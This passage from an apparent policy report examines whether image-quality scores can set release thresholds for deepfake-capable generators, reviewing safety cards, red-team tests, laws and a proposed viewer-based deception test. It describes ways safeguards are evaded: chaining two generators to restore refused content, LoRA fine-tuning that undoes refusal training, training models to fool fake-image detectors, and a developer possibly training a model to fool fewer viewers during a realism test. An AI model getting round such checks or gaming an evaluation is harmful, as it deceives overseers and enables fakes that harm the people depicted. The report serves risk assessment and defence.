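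A low score is less informative. A general-purpose model with a low score probably can't invent a convincing photograph from a written prompt, but it might still be good at editing uploaded photographs. If the weights are public, someone can also adapt the model to a particular face. So a developer can't infer from mediocre general scores that a model is safe to release.

Among current leading models, the argument that aggregate quality scores predict misuse-relevant capability is too weak to support a threshold. The models' scores are close together, a high overall score doesn't guarantee skill at everything, and the model people like best can be poor at preserving a face. The existing studies also omit the most important comparison, which would test a large group of recent generators on both general quality and whether viewers recognise a named person in a fake and believe it is a photograph.

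Such a study would be worth doing, but even a high correlation wouldn't show where to set the release threshold. Researchers would still need viewer tests on many models to set it, and would have to repeat some of those tests whenever training methods changed, because a new method might improve faces without improving much else.

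## What have release decisions actually been based on?

No developer of a major image generator appears to have published a rule that restricts a model once its FID, precision or preference score passes a set level. Developers have withheld models, limited what users can upload and added filters, but they explained these decisions by citing likely harms, users' freedom and how well the filters work. They report quality scores mostly to show that the product is good.

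### Three decisions in 2022

OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and at first opened it only to a small group of testers. It barred them from sharing realistic faces generated by the model. In September, after improving its filters, OpenAI began letting users upload photographs of faces for editing. These rules applied specifically to images of faces, regardless of the model's overall image quality.

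In May 2022 Google researchers announced Imagen. Its FID of 7.27 on COCO, the collection of everyday scenes, was a record, well ahead of DALL·E 2's 10.39. Google released neither the code nor a public demo. The researchers cited the risk of misuse and the biased and offensive material in training data scraped from the web. They also reported that raters preferred Imagen's pictures more often when they contained no people, so the model was relatively weak at depicting people, the subject that matters most here.

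Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion that August. The licence prohibited various harmful uses, and the standard software included a filter for sexual images that users could switch off. The model card compared versions by FID at several guidance scales but didn't present those scores as a reason for release. Google and Stability AI both knew how their models scored but differed over openness and acceptable risk, which FID can't measure.

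### GPT-4o: a more realistic model with looser rules

OpenAI was still refusing many requests for pictures of politicians in 2024. In the month before the US election, it rejected more than 250,000 requests to depict the candidates on the two main parties' tickets, according to Greene (2025).

In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to GPT-4o. Its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described the generator as significantly more capable than DALL·E 3, able to produce photorealistic pictures and to transform uploaded ones, and acknowledged that these abilities brought new risks. But OpenAI also relaxed its rules on public figures, replacing blanket restrictions with a way for people to opt out of being depicted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by BGR that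 the company didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to protect.

A threshold based on image quality would instead have led towards tighter rules for the better model. OpenAI's reasons concerned fairness and creative freedom, and someone could accept or reject them without knowing the model's scores. The opt-out also has a weakness for private people, because a student whose classmate wants to fake a picture of her may never have heard of the list.

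### Sora 2: limits on likeness without a measurement of it

OpenAI was more cautious six months later with Sora 2, which makes video with sound. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says the model's "hyperrealistic" output raised concerns about likeness and deception. At launch, OpenAI invited a limited number of users and restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person. It blocked all video uploads and all requests to depict public figures. Real people could appear only if they opted in through a feature called cameo.

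These limits addressed the right capability. A user who can't upload a photograph of a neighbour is much less likely to get a recognisable video of him. But the system card contains no measurement of how recognisable the people in Sora 2's videos were or how many viewers thought the videos were real, so OpenAI must have judged the danger in some other way.

OpenAI did measure its safeguards. It ran thousands of adversarial prompts, written to get forbidden content, through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is trained to comply with requests, and checked whether the production filters caught the resulting videos. The filters blocked 98.4% of the unsafe sexual videos that used a person's likeness and 95.5% of those that broke the rules on political persuasion. OpenAI also measured the other error a threshold can cause, which is blocking harmless videos. The filters let through 97.6%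 and 98.7% of harmless videos in the same two categories.

OpenAI could also have used the helpful-only version to test realism. It already had videos from this model, which didn't refuse requests, and could have mixed some of them with real footage and shown the mix to viewers.

Soon afterwards, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news claims, asked Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims. In *OpenAI's Sora*, they report getting realistic videos for 16 of them despite the filters. With only 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 94%. The result is also compatible with OpenAI's figures, because a video can support a false claim without showing a public figure or breaking the rule on political persuasion. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was shutting Sora down, so the launch limits are now a historical example.

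### Google and Microsoft compared each model with the last one

Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) comes closest to putting quality scores and a release decision in the same document. It reports that people compared Imagen 4's images with those of rival models on 1,600 prompts, and that Google turned their choices into Elo ratings. Google also used automatic metrics for image quality and for how well images matched their prompts. It tested separately for policy violations such as violence, hate and explicit sexual content, and Imagen 4 did about as well as Imagen 3 or better. Specialist teams outside the development group ran further tests on child safety and representation.

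An internal body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviews such results before a launch and makes the release decision. The card doesn't include any result that would have led the council to refuse. The quality scores may have influenced its members, who could reasonably worry more about a model with excellent photorealism. But an outsider can't tell whether they did, or predict what the council would do with a model that scored 50 Elo points higher.

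Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) also reports an Elo score, based on which images raters preferred in categories such as branding, cartoons and photorealism. Microsoft lists "high-fidelity portraits" with accurate facial structure among the model's strengths and forbids using the model to impersonate real people, but doesn't report how well it can do so. The safety tests concentrated on the safeguards in Microsoft's products. The card reports their results without numbers, describing performance as "broadly consistent with the prior model version".

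Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible way to catch a filter that has stopped working. As a release rule, it can drift, like any ranking-based threshold. It also leaves out whether the images have become more convincing, which is the change that matters for fakes. If the new filters let through as many forbidden portraits as the old ones, but the portraits are much more convincing, the safety result would be "broadly consistent" even though the danger had grown.

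### The two ChatGPT Images cards

The two system cards OpenAI published in 2026 are the most detailed public documents on how a leading image generator was tested before release. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) appeared on 21 April and the card for version 2.5 on 8 September. The later card warns that "heightened realism" could allow more convincing deepfakes, in almost the same words as the April card. Each card compares its model with the previous one, so OpenAI has said twice in five months that its generator had become better at making convincing deepfakes.

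Neither card includes a measurement of realism or likeness, such as a human error rate, an acceptance rate for fakes or a face-matching result. A reader can't tell whether viewers would believe 30% or 80% of the new model's fakes, or how much of the increase came with each version.

Outside evidence on likeness at the launch of 2.5 was informal. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found the new version much better at keeping people and pets looking like themselves. The tasks it described involved a photograph of a cat, a friend's tattoo and a logo, so they provide little evidence of whether the model could reproduce a stranger's face from one picture.

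The April card contains a careful test of the filters. One set of filters checks the request before generation, and another checks the uploaded and finished images. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images and ran them with the filters set to record what they would have blocked. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI tested both the model's standard mode and its "thinking" mode, which reasons and uses tools before drawing. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden images that OpenAI ran the prompts more than once in that mode.

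| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules, before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the filters missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Unsafe images left, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The last row is the product of the two above it:

unsafe images left = share that break the rules × share of those that the filters miss

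The two modes reach nearly the same result in different ways. In standard mode, the model often made forbidden pictures, but the filters caught nearly all of them. In thinking mode, the filters missed three times as large a share, but the model had usually turned the request into something harmless first. OpenAI attributes this to training the thinking model to give a safe version of what the user asked for.

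For version 2.5, OpenAI tested two models, Sunburst and Flare, with version 2.0 as a baseline. Across all categories, an unsafe image would have reached the user in 1.09% of adversarial prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with version 2.0. The table gives part of OpenAI's breakdown.

| Category | Sunburst: safe image | Sunburst: unsafe, blocked | Sunburst: unsafe, shown | Version 2.0: unsafe, shown |
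|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

None of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant. In the political row, for example, the percentages are consistent with one unsafe image shown for Sunburst and three for version 2.0, out of 282 prompts. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same prompts and counts only those where the outcomes differ. Even if version 2.0 also failed on the prompt that Sunburst failed, the models differ on only two prompts, and both would favour the same model half the time by chance.

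The table has no separate row for fakes of real people. OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in the "other" category, together with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. Some fakes presumably fall under the sexual and political headings as well. So nobody outside the company can calculate a rate for these fakes, which are the harm that OpenAI singles out as growing with realism.

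The results for version 2.0 also changed between the two cards. In standard mode, the share of images that were unsafe and undetected was 0.87% in April and 1.64% in September. Different prompts, grading or settings could explain the gap, and OpenAI cautions that the later results apply to one fixed set of prompts and one configuration of the safeguards. If release had required a share below 1%, version 2.0 would have passed the first test and failed the second.

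### Why a safeguard rate doesn't describe the model

For a hosted service, the share of unsafe images that reach users matters because the public uses the model with its filters. A model that could make terrible images is less dangerous if almost none reach users. OpenAI's numbers are useful evidence of that share.

These rates depend on the filters, so they aren't evidence about what the model itself can do. OpenAI could lower them by tightening a filter without changing the weights, and they would rise if the filter failed. In the sexual category, Sunburst produced a safe image for only about one adversarial prompt in ten, and the safeguards stopped nearly all the rest. If a similar model's weights were public, a user could run it without the safeguards, and the 0.52% rate would no longer apply.

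The rate also treats every unsafe image as equal. A crude fake of a senator and a perfect one both count as one failure. Suppose 10,000 people try to make a forbidden fake. With version 2.0's overall rate, 164 would succeed, and with Sunburst's, 109. If viewers believed 20% of the older model's fakes and 40% of the newer one's, the number of convincing fakes would be

version 2.0: 164 × 0.20 ≈ 33

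version 2.5: 109 × 0.40 ≈ 44

The number of convincing fakes would have risen by a third even though the safeguards had improved by a third. The 20% and 40% are invented because OpenAI has published no actual figures, so we can't tell from the two percentages in the cards whether stronger filters made up for greater realism.

### The one review of images that changed the safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets formal capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An earlier version also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. Deepfakes now fall under OpenAI's usage policies, which have no capability threshold.

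For version 2.0, OpenAI tested whether the model's images could help a novice make a biotoxin or another dangerous substance. Testers wrote prompts meant to produce such images, including infographics, and a bioweapons expert examined the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged the images accurate enough to give a novice some help. OpenAI hasn't reported a similar test for deepfakes.

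OpenAI responded by applying the safeguards it would use for a model with high capability in biology. It adapted its biological safety policy to images, applied the policy to all inputs and outputs, and used 772 images to test the monitor that enforces it. The company also reviews conversations for repeated misuse and can suspend the accounts involved.

The expert checked whether the infographic's content was correct and usable, which is what makes such an image dangerous. This assessment didn't require an aggregate quality score. The infographic could have been ugly, and a preference score might have ranked it below a harmless picture.

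For version 2.5, OpenAI relied on a different test, which gave the image generator existing biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models and told it to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer. Graders then marked the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the "High" threshold in either area, but OpenAI kept the biology safeguards as a precaution. The company can compare the results of this test with a fixed threshold, but answering questions inside a picture is an odd use of an image generator, and the expert's review for version 2.0 was closer to how someone would misuse one.

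The same approach would work for fakes of real people, with viewers in place of the bioweapons expert. OpenAI has already tested an image generator directly for a rarer and more technical harm, so the difficulty of testing isn't the obstacle.

### The Brennan Center's tests of six generators

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested finished products from the outside before the 2026 US midterms. To get fake evidence for common myths about election fraud, its researchers first asked chatbots to write 100 prompts that anyone could paste into an image generator. Most of the chatbots refused, but Grok wrote the prompts, the center's Lawrence Norden told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

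All six image generators in the spring test made deceptive election images, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The Brennan Center ran its prompts again in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one of the six companies. Two had made convincing fakes easier to produce, and the other three had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

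OpenAI was the company that improved. In the spring, ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by October ChatGPT was answering the prompts about election fraud with cartoons. OpenAI had released ChatGPT Images 2.5, its most realistic generator yet, with "heightened realism", in between. A quality score on ordinary prompts could have risen over the same months, and it would not have measured the drop in realism on the election-fraud prompts.

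Google and Meta went the other way. Gemini's images looked more realistic than in the spring and no longer carried a visible watermark, although an invisible one remained. In October, Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting, with some garbled text, so its refusal to make one in April showed little about what users could get later.

Two other findings suggest that testing one model at a time can miss risks. In the first round, a slower version of ChatGPT would make a false Homeland Security memo only with a watermark calling it fictional, but the fast version removed the watermark on request. (OpenAI had fixed this by October.) And when the researchers prompted Runway, another generator, for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, it made the scene with ordinary letters instead. They then uploaded that image to Gemini, which put the ballots back when asked. Ahmed concludes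 that an outright refusal may sometimes be better than a partial one. A release test can therefore count one product's image as safe even though a small edit in another product would turn it into a fake.

These tests show what each product makes in response to a particular set of prompts, not what share of viewers would believe the results. The results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In the same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator made images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The contrast with ChatGPT's cartoons may arise because a request to smear a named candidate meets different safeguards from a request for a stuffed ballot box. Nor is the 80% directly comparable with the 0.35% in OpenAI's political category, because OpenAI counted breaches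 of its own policies on its own prompts, while NewsGuard counted images that spread a false claim.

### Does the law use a quality metric?

None of the main laws on deepfakes sets a limit based on FID, a preference score or any other measure of image quality. Most regulate the image or its publication and contain little about which models a developer may release.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. An AI image counts as a "digital forgery" only if the person in it is identifiable and a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic picture. These criteria are close to what direct tests measure, likeness and realism, but a court applies them to one image after someone has published it. The definition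 might also leave out images that humiliate a person without looking real, which caused part of the harm in the Grok case.

Governments have also moved against tools that digitally undress people. In January 2026 the UK government said it would make supplying them a crime. In March the European Parliament voted to add a similar ban to the EU's AI Act, with an exemption for systems whose safety measures effectively prevent such images. EU negotiators agreed on a ban in May. Under Parliament's version, two equally capable models could be treated differently because one had better safeguards. This approach makes sense for hosted services but is hard to apply to open weights.

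California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Because coverage depends on audience size, a tool that makes superb forgeries but has only 10,000 users is exempt. Developers of covered generators must put provenance data in their images to label them as AI-made, and must offer the public a free detection tool. Norden pointed out to Hendrix that one company's tool doesn't have to recognise another's labels. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots the Brennan Center tested after the law took effect didn't check for the labels.

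The EU's AI Act also relies on labels for deepfakes, which it defines as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Developers must mark their generators' output in a way that software can read, and people who make a deepfake with AI must generally disclose that they used AI.

The Act does contain a numerical threshold for models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties to test for and reduce that risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A rough estimate shows how far this is from a test of image quality. A common approximation for training compute is

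calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

where a token is a small patch of an image or a piece of text. Microsoft gives MAI-Image-2.6 about 20 billion parameters. A model of that size would have to process about 83 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. At 4,096 tokens per image, that is roughly 20 billion images, counting repeats. A developer could plausibly train an excellent image generator with far less, and adapting an open-weight model to one person's face takes a tiny fraction of it.

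The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of users, benchmark results, and the state of the art for each type of output, with text-to-image models among the examples. This is the closest any of these laws comes to using a quality metric. The Commission could consider an image benchmark, but the Act doesn't name one or say what score would count.

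## How could a release threshold be set on direct tests?

The protocol below is an illustration with invented numbers. It follows the order Koessler and colleagues recommend for setting a capability threshold: deciding how much harm is tolerable, modeling how the harm would happen, then finding the capability level at which the harm would exceed that limit.

### An illustrative protocol

A direct test could focus on one narrow harm, such as someone making a fake photograph of a private person and sending it to that person's employer. The fake works if a colleague recognises the person and believes the photograph is real. The deception rate is the share of judgements in which both happen. Sexual fakes would need a separate test because they can do harm even when nobody believes they are real.

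At each of five workplaces, the tester recruits ten volunteers, varied in age, sex and ancestry, and ten of their colleagues as viewers. Each volunteer supplies 20 ordinary photographs and approves a fixed list of scenes, such as sleeping at a desk. The tester gives the model ten of each volunteer's photographs, makes up to 100 images of that volunteer, repairs flaws with further edits, and keeps the best two. Each viewer then sees the 20 fakes from their own workplace mixed with 20 genuine photographs that the model never received. Viewers name the person in each picture and say whether they think it is real. The five workplaces produce 1,000 judgements of fakes in total.

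To measure the model itself, the developer switches off refusals and filters for this test. A second test covers the whole system. Testers use the finished product as a determined forger would, rewording refused requests and editing the results, and count the share of sessions that end with a fake. OpenAI tested the whole system for ChatGPT Images 2.5, but it counted unsafe images per prompt rather than per session, and a forger can try many prompts.

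To set the cut-off, suppose society would tolerate 100 deceived employers a year from one release. Suppose also that 10,000 people a year will try, that each successful forger sends one picture to one employer, and that the safeguards of a hosted service let 5% of them get a fake. Then

highest tolerable deception rate = 100 ÷ (10,000 × 0.05) = 20%

Open weights come with no working filters, but perhaps only 20% of those people have the hardware and skill to run the model. The highest tolerable rate is then 100 ÷ (10,000 × 0.20), or 5%.

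| Deception rate without safeguards | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Release with the tested safeguards | Release |
| 5% to 20% | Release with the tested safeguards | Withhold the weights |
| Above 20% | Delay until stronger safeguards pass a new system test | Withhold the weights |

A hosted model with a deception rate of 40% would need safeguards that let only 2.5% of people get a fake.

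Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also recommend a lower capability threshold for open weights. They wrote the framework at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, to cover general-purpose models. They argue that an open release reaches every kind of user at once, including professional teams that can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

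The developer should fix the cut-offs before seeing any results because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. Outsiders also need to be able to check the cut-offs. Every company covered by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify.

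The least reliable number in the calculation is the estimate that 10,000 people will try, which is a guess. Because such estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could instead require the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release.

### How many judgements are enough?

For n independent judgements and a measured rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is

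margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 judgements and a rate near 50%, the margin is about 3 percentage points. But the judgements in this protocol aren't independent. A trusting viewer will accept many fakes, and a badly drawn hand will give the same fake away to many viewers. An approximate correction is

effective n = n / (1 + (v − 1)a + (m − 1)b)

Here v is the number of fakes each viewer judges (20 in the protocol), m is the number of viewers who judge each fake (10 in the protocol), a is the correlation between judgements by the same viewer, and b is the correlation between judgements of the same fake. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.2, the 1,000 judgements give about as much information as 267 independent ones, and the margin of error near 50% doubles to 6 percentage points.

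Adding viewers has limited benefit. With only 100 fakes and the same correlations, even an unlimited number of viewers couldn't raise the effective number above 500. Recruiting more volunteers and making more fakes would help more.

A cautious rule would clear a model only if the upper end of the margin of error is below the cut-off. Suppose the measured rate is 17%, with a margin of about 4.5 points. The true rate could be 21.5%, so the model fails the 20% cut-off. If the developer tripled the number of workplaces and got the same result, the margin would shrink to 2.6 points and the model would pass. This rule accepts more false alarms in return for fewer misses. Koessler and colleagues treat that balance as a value judgement, which statistics can't settle.

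The system test raises a different problem, because good safeguards may produce no failures even if the true failure rate is above zero. If that rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So seeing no failures in 300 trials still allows a rate of about 1%. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. In OpenAI's extremism category, the safeguards let through none of Sunburst's unsafe images. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 39 prompts. If that was the sample size, the true rate on similar prompts could be as high as 7%.

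### Judging harm or safeguards instead of capability

Some researchers think capability is the wrong quantity to limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* argues that capability thresholds capture whether harm is possible but often neglect the circumstances that make it likely. It also calls them poorly suited to risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as those to fundamental rights. *CENTRY* (2026) adds that risk depends on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself.

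Wu and colleagues apply this reasoning to images. A forged payment screenshot causes a loss if the accounts team accepts it as proof, but not if they check the transaction records. Similarly, an employer who asks the employee about a suspicious photograph is harder to deceive than one who acts on it immediately.

These objections are right about what matters, but a developer can't observe the harm before release. The protocol's formula partly accounts for this by including the number of people who will try and the share who get past the safeguards. If the developer adds a button that makes editing other people's photographs easy, as X did with Grok, the number of people who try might rise from 10,000 to 100,000. The highest tolerable deception rate would then fall from 20% to 2%, even though the model hadn't changed. The formula still leaves out humiliation, distress and loss of privacy,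 which don't depend on deception, so a developer would need separate rules for them.

A threshold on safeguards alone would be simpler because it would need no viewers, only a count of the forbidden images that reach users. For a hosted service, it would cover much of the danger. But like OpenAI's published rates, it wouldn't measure how convincing a fake is and wouldn't apply to public weights.

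### What if every model already passes?

In 2025, Kramer and colleagues found that viewers could barely tell ChatGPT's fake celebrity photographs from real ones. If the leading hosted and open-weight models all exceed the release threshold, it no longer separates one release from another.

One response is to limit added risk instead of total risk. Suppose forgers deceive 400 employers a year with existing tools and would deceive 460 after a new release. The 60 added cases are within a limit of 100, but the total is far above it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which represents an industry view, favours frameworks for risks where a new model does more than replace existing tools with something similarly effective. Koessler and colleagues also usually prefer to limit added risk when AI worsens an existing problem, as long as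 the limit is an absolute number. A percentage limit would treat a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks the same as a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, although the first is much worse.

To measure added risk, a developer has to choose a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which deals with language models, starts by estimating the risk without them, using historical rates and case studies. The baseline can instead include the most dangerous AI models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. If the baseline includes existing models, the total risk can drift upward, as it can with a ranking-based threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using a developer's earlier open-weight release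 to justify the next one.

Competitors' models are a tempting baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. They say this would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged only if bad actors know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both.

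All three conditions are doubtful for fake photographs. A teenager who wants to fake a picture of a teacher may not know about a particular open-weight model or own a computer that can run it. Using two models can also help, as the Brennan Center showed with Runway and Gemini.

Williams and colleagues also raise a legal problem, using the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all five liable. Developers might face similar claims when several models contribute to an intimate fake. Even so, companies have been moving towards such comparisons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause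 unilaterally when a model approaches a red line, and some of them cite competitors' behaviour.

For a hosted service, the best reply is to keep the absolute threshold and make the safeguards strong enough to meet it. If every leading model has a deception rate of 40%, each needs safeguards that meet the 2.5% limit. Testers can also move to harder tasks on which the models still differ, such as faking a person from one photograph or producing five consistent pictures of the same event.

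The reply is weaker for open weights, because withholding a model won't stop a skilled forger who can already download an equally capable one for free. But the new model might be easier to run or adapt, so the developer should measure that difference before assuming that the release adds no risk.

### Weights that anyone can alter

A test of the original weights can seriously understate what an open-weight model will do in practice. Many of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted use a small add-on called a LoRA, which adapts a model to one person's face. A user can make one in 15 minutes with as few as 20 images and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Someone without the skill can pay another person to make one. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) studied paid requests on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found that those for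 LoRAs were prominent.

Training a model to refuse doesn't solve the problem. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. It also reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

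Tse and colleagues say that removing dangerous material from the training data is more durable because users can't reactivate something the model never learned, but that this fails when the user supplies the missing information. A forger can do that for likeness by uploading a photograph of the face. Filtering is more promising for sexual content, although someone with enough explicit images could still train the model on them.

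The tester should therefore attack the model before release. In the protocol, this would mean training a LoRA on each volunteer's photographs, combining it with the best public add-on for realism, and using the highest resulting deception rate. Such tests are rare even for language models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a test of harmful retraining before release. They also warn that testing every possible alteration would take too much computing power. The cut-off should therefore include a margin for methods the tester missed or that appear later.

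Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through a hosted service, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives developers time to learn from early misuse, but it can't show them what people will do once they can alter the weights.

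### Training a generator to pass

Developers can train a generator to score well on a realism test. *RealGen* did this with the open-weight model FLUX.1-dev, using two fake-image detectors as the test. The researchers also trained a language model to rewrite users' prompts for the same purpose, and it learned to ask for small imperfections and add phrases such as "shot on iPhone". GPT-5 then compared each version's images with real photographs and chose the more realistic one. A 50% selection rate for generated images would mean that GPT-5 chose them as often as the real photographs.

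| Reward used in training | Generated image chosen over the real photograph | HPSv3 preference score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 13.58 |
| HPSv2.1 | 19.1% | Not reported |
| PickScore | 23.0% | Not reported |
| Fake-image detectors | 43.4% | 13.61 |
| Fake-image detectors, with prompt rewriting | 50.2% | 11.11 |

The training took about 230 steps on eight powerful graphics processors. Part of the improvement carried over to a detector that the researchers hadn't used in training. Before prompt rewriting, that detector's average realism score for the images rose from about 15 to 32 out of 100. The table uses GPT-5's judgments rather than those of human viewers, so it doesn't show how many people would believe the images.

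Keeping an official test secret wouldn't prevent this kind of training. *AdaGen* (2026) describes a method that needs no outside test, because it trains the system controlling the generator against its own discriminator, as in a GAN. Developers have commercial reasons to use such methods whether or not a regulator tests for realism.

If training makes a model's fakes more convincing to people, its deception rate should rise, which is what the test is meant to detect. The greater worry is that a developer could train a model to fool fewer people during the test, for example by giving people waxy skin in the scenes that testers are known to use. An outside tester could publish the method but keep the volunteers and scenes private, and replace both for each round.

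### Time, money and consent

The protocol involves 50 volunteers and 50 viewers. If each received £50, the payments would come to £5,000, and spending two hours on each volunteer's fakes would add 100 hours of work. A large company that releases a few models a year could easily afford this. A university group would find it harder, so a public institute might keep a shared panel of volunteers and viewers. Recruiting and testing could still take weeks, which is awkward for a company that updates its model every month.

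Volunteers take a risk, because a convincing fake of them could leak. They should be able to withdraw, and the tester should keep the images on controlled machines and delete them after the test. The tester should also tell viewers which pictures were fake, so that nobody leaves believing something false about a colleague.

No tester should make sexual images of volunteers. A tester could measure likeness in clothed pictures and test explicit content with invented adults, but the two results wouldn't show exactly how often a model can combine a real person's likeness with explicit content. Tests on private volunteers also can't show what a model has learned about celebrities from its training data. For that, the tester would need public figures who consent, such as actors.

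### Quality scores as a trigger

Because direct tests are slow, a developer needs a quick way to decide when to run extra ones. Koessler and colleagues similarly use training compute as an initial filter for models that need closer examination. Quality scores could do this for image generators. The developer would run the direct test before every major release, and again whenever a smaller update made a quality score jump.

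*RealGen*'s results give a rough idea of how well this might work. For seven of its 15 systems, GPT-5 chose the generated image over the real photograph at least 30% of the time. A rule to test every system with an HPSv3 score above 12 would have caught six of those seven, but it would also have required testing five of the other eight. It would have missed the most convincing system, the version of *RealGen* with prompt rewriting. The cut-off of 12 was also chosen with these results in hand, so one chosen in advance would probably do worse.

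A rule based on jumps in image-quality scores would have failed here. When the researchers trained FLUX.1-dev against the detectors, its success against real photographs more than tripled, but its HPSv3 score rose by only 0.03. With prompt rewriting, the score fell. The developer should therefore investigate large score changes in either direction and add a fake-image detector as a trigger, since the detector left out of training did detect the change.

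False alarms will happen too, because reward hacking can raise a score while the images get worse. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tracks simple properties such as brightness, saturation and contrast, which reward hacking can push to extremes. If a preference score and saturation jump together, the developer should look at the images before recruiting viewers.

The trigger should be sensitive, because a false alarm wastes some money and a few weeks, while a miss could put a dangerous update into use. The developer also needs to measure how often the trigger misses dangerous changes by running the direct test on a random sample of updates that didn't set it off. Even if 30 such checks found no dangerous change, about 10% of all the updates that didn't set off the trigger could still contain one.
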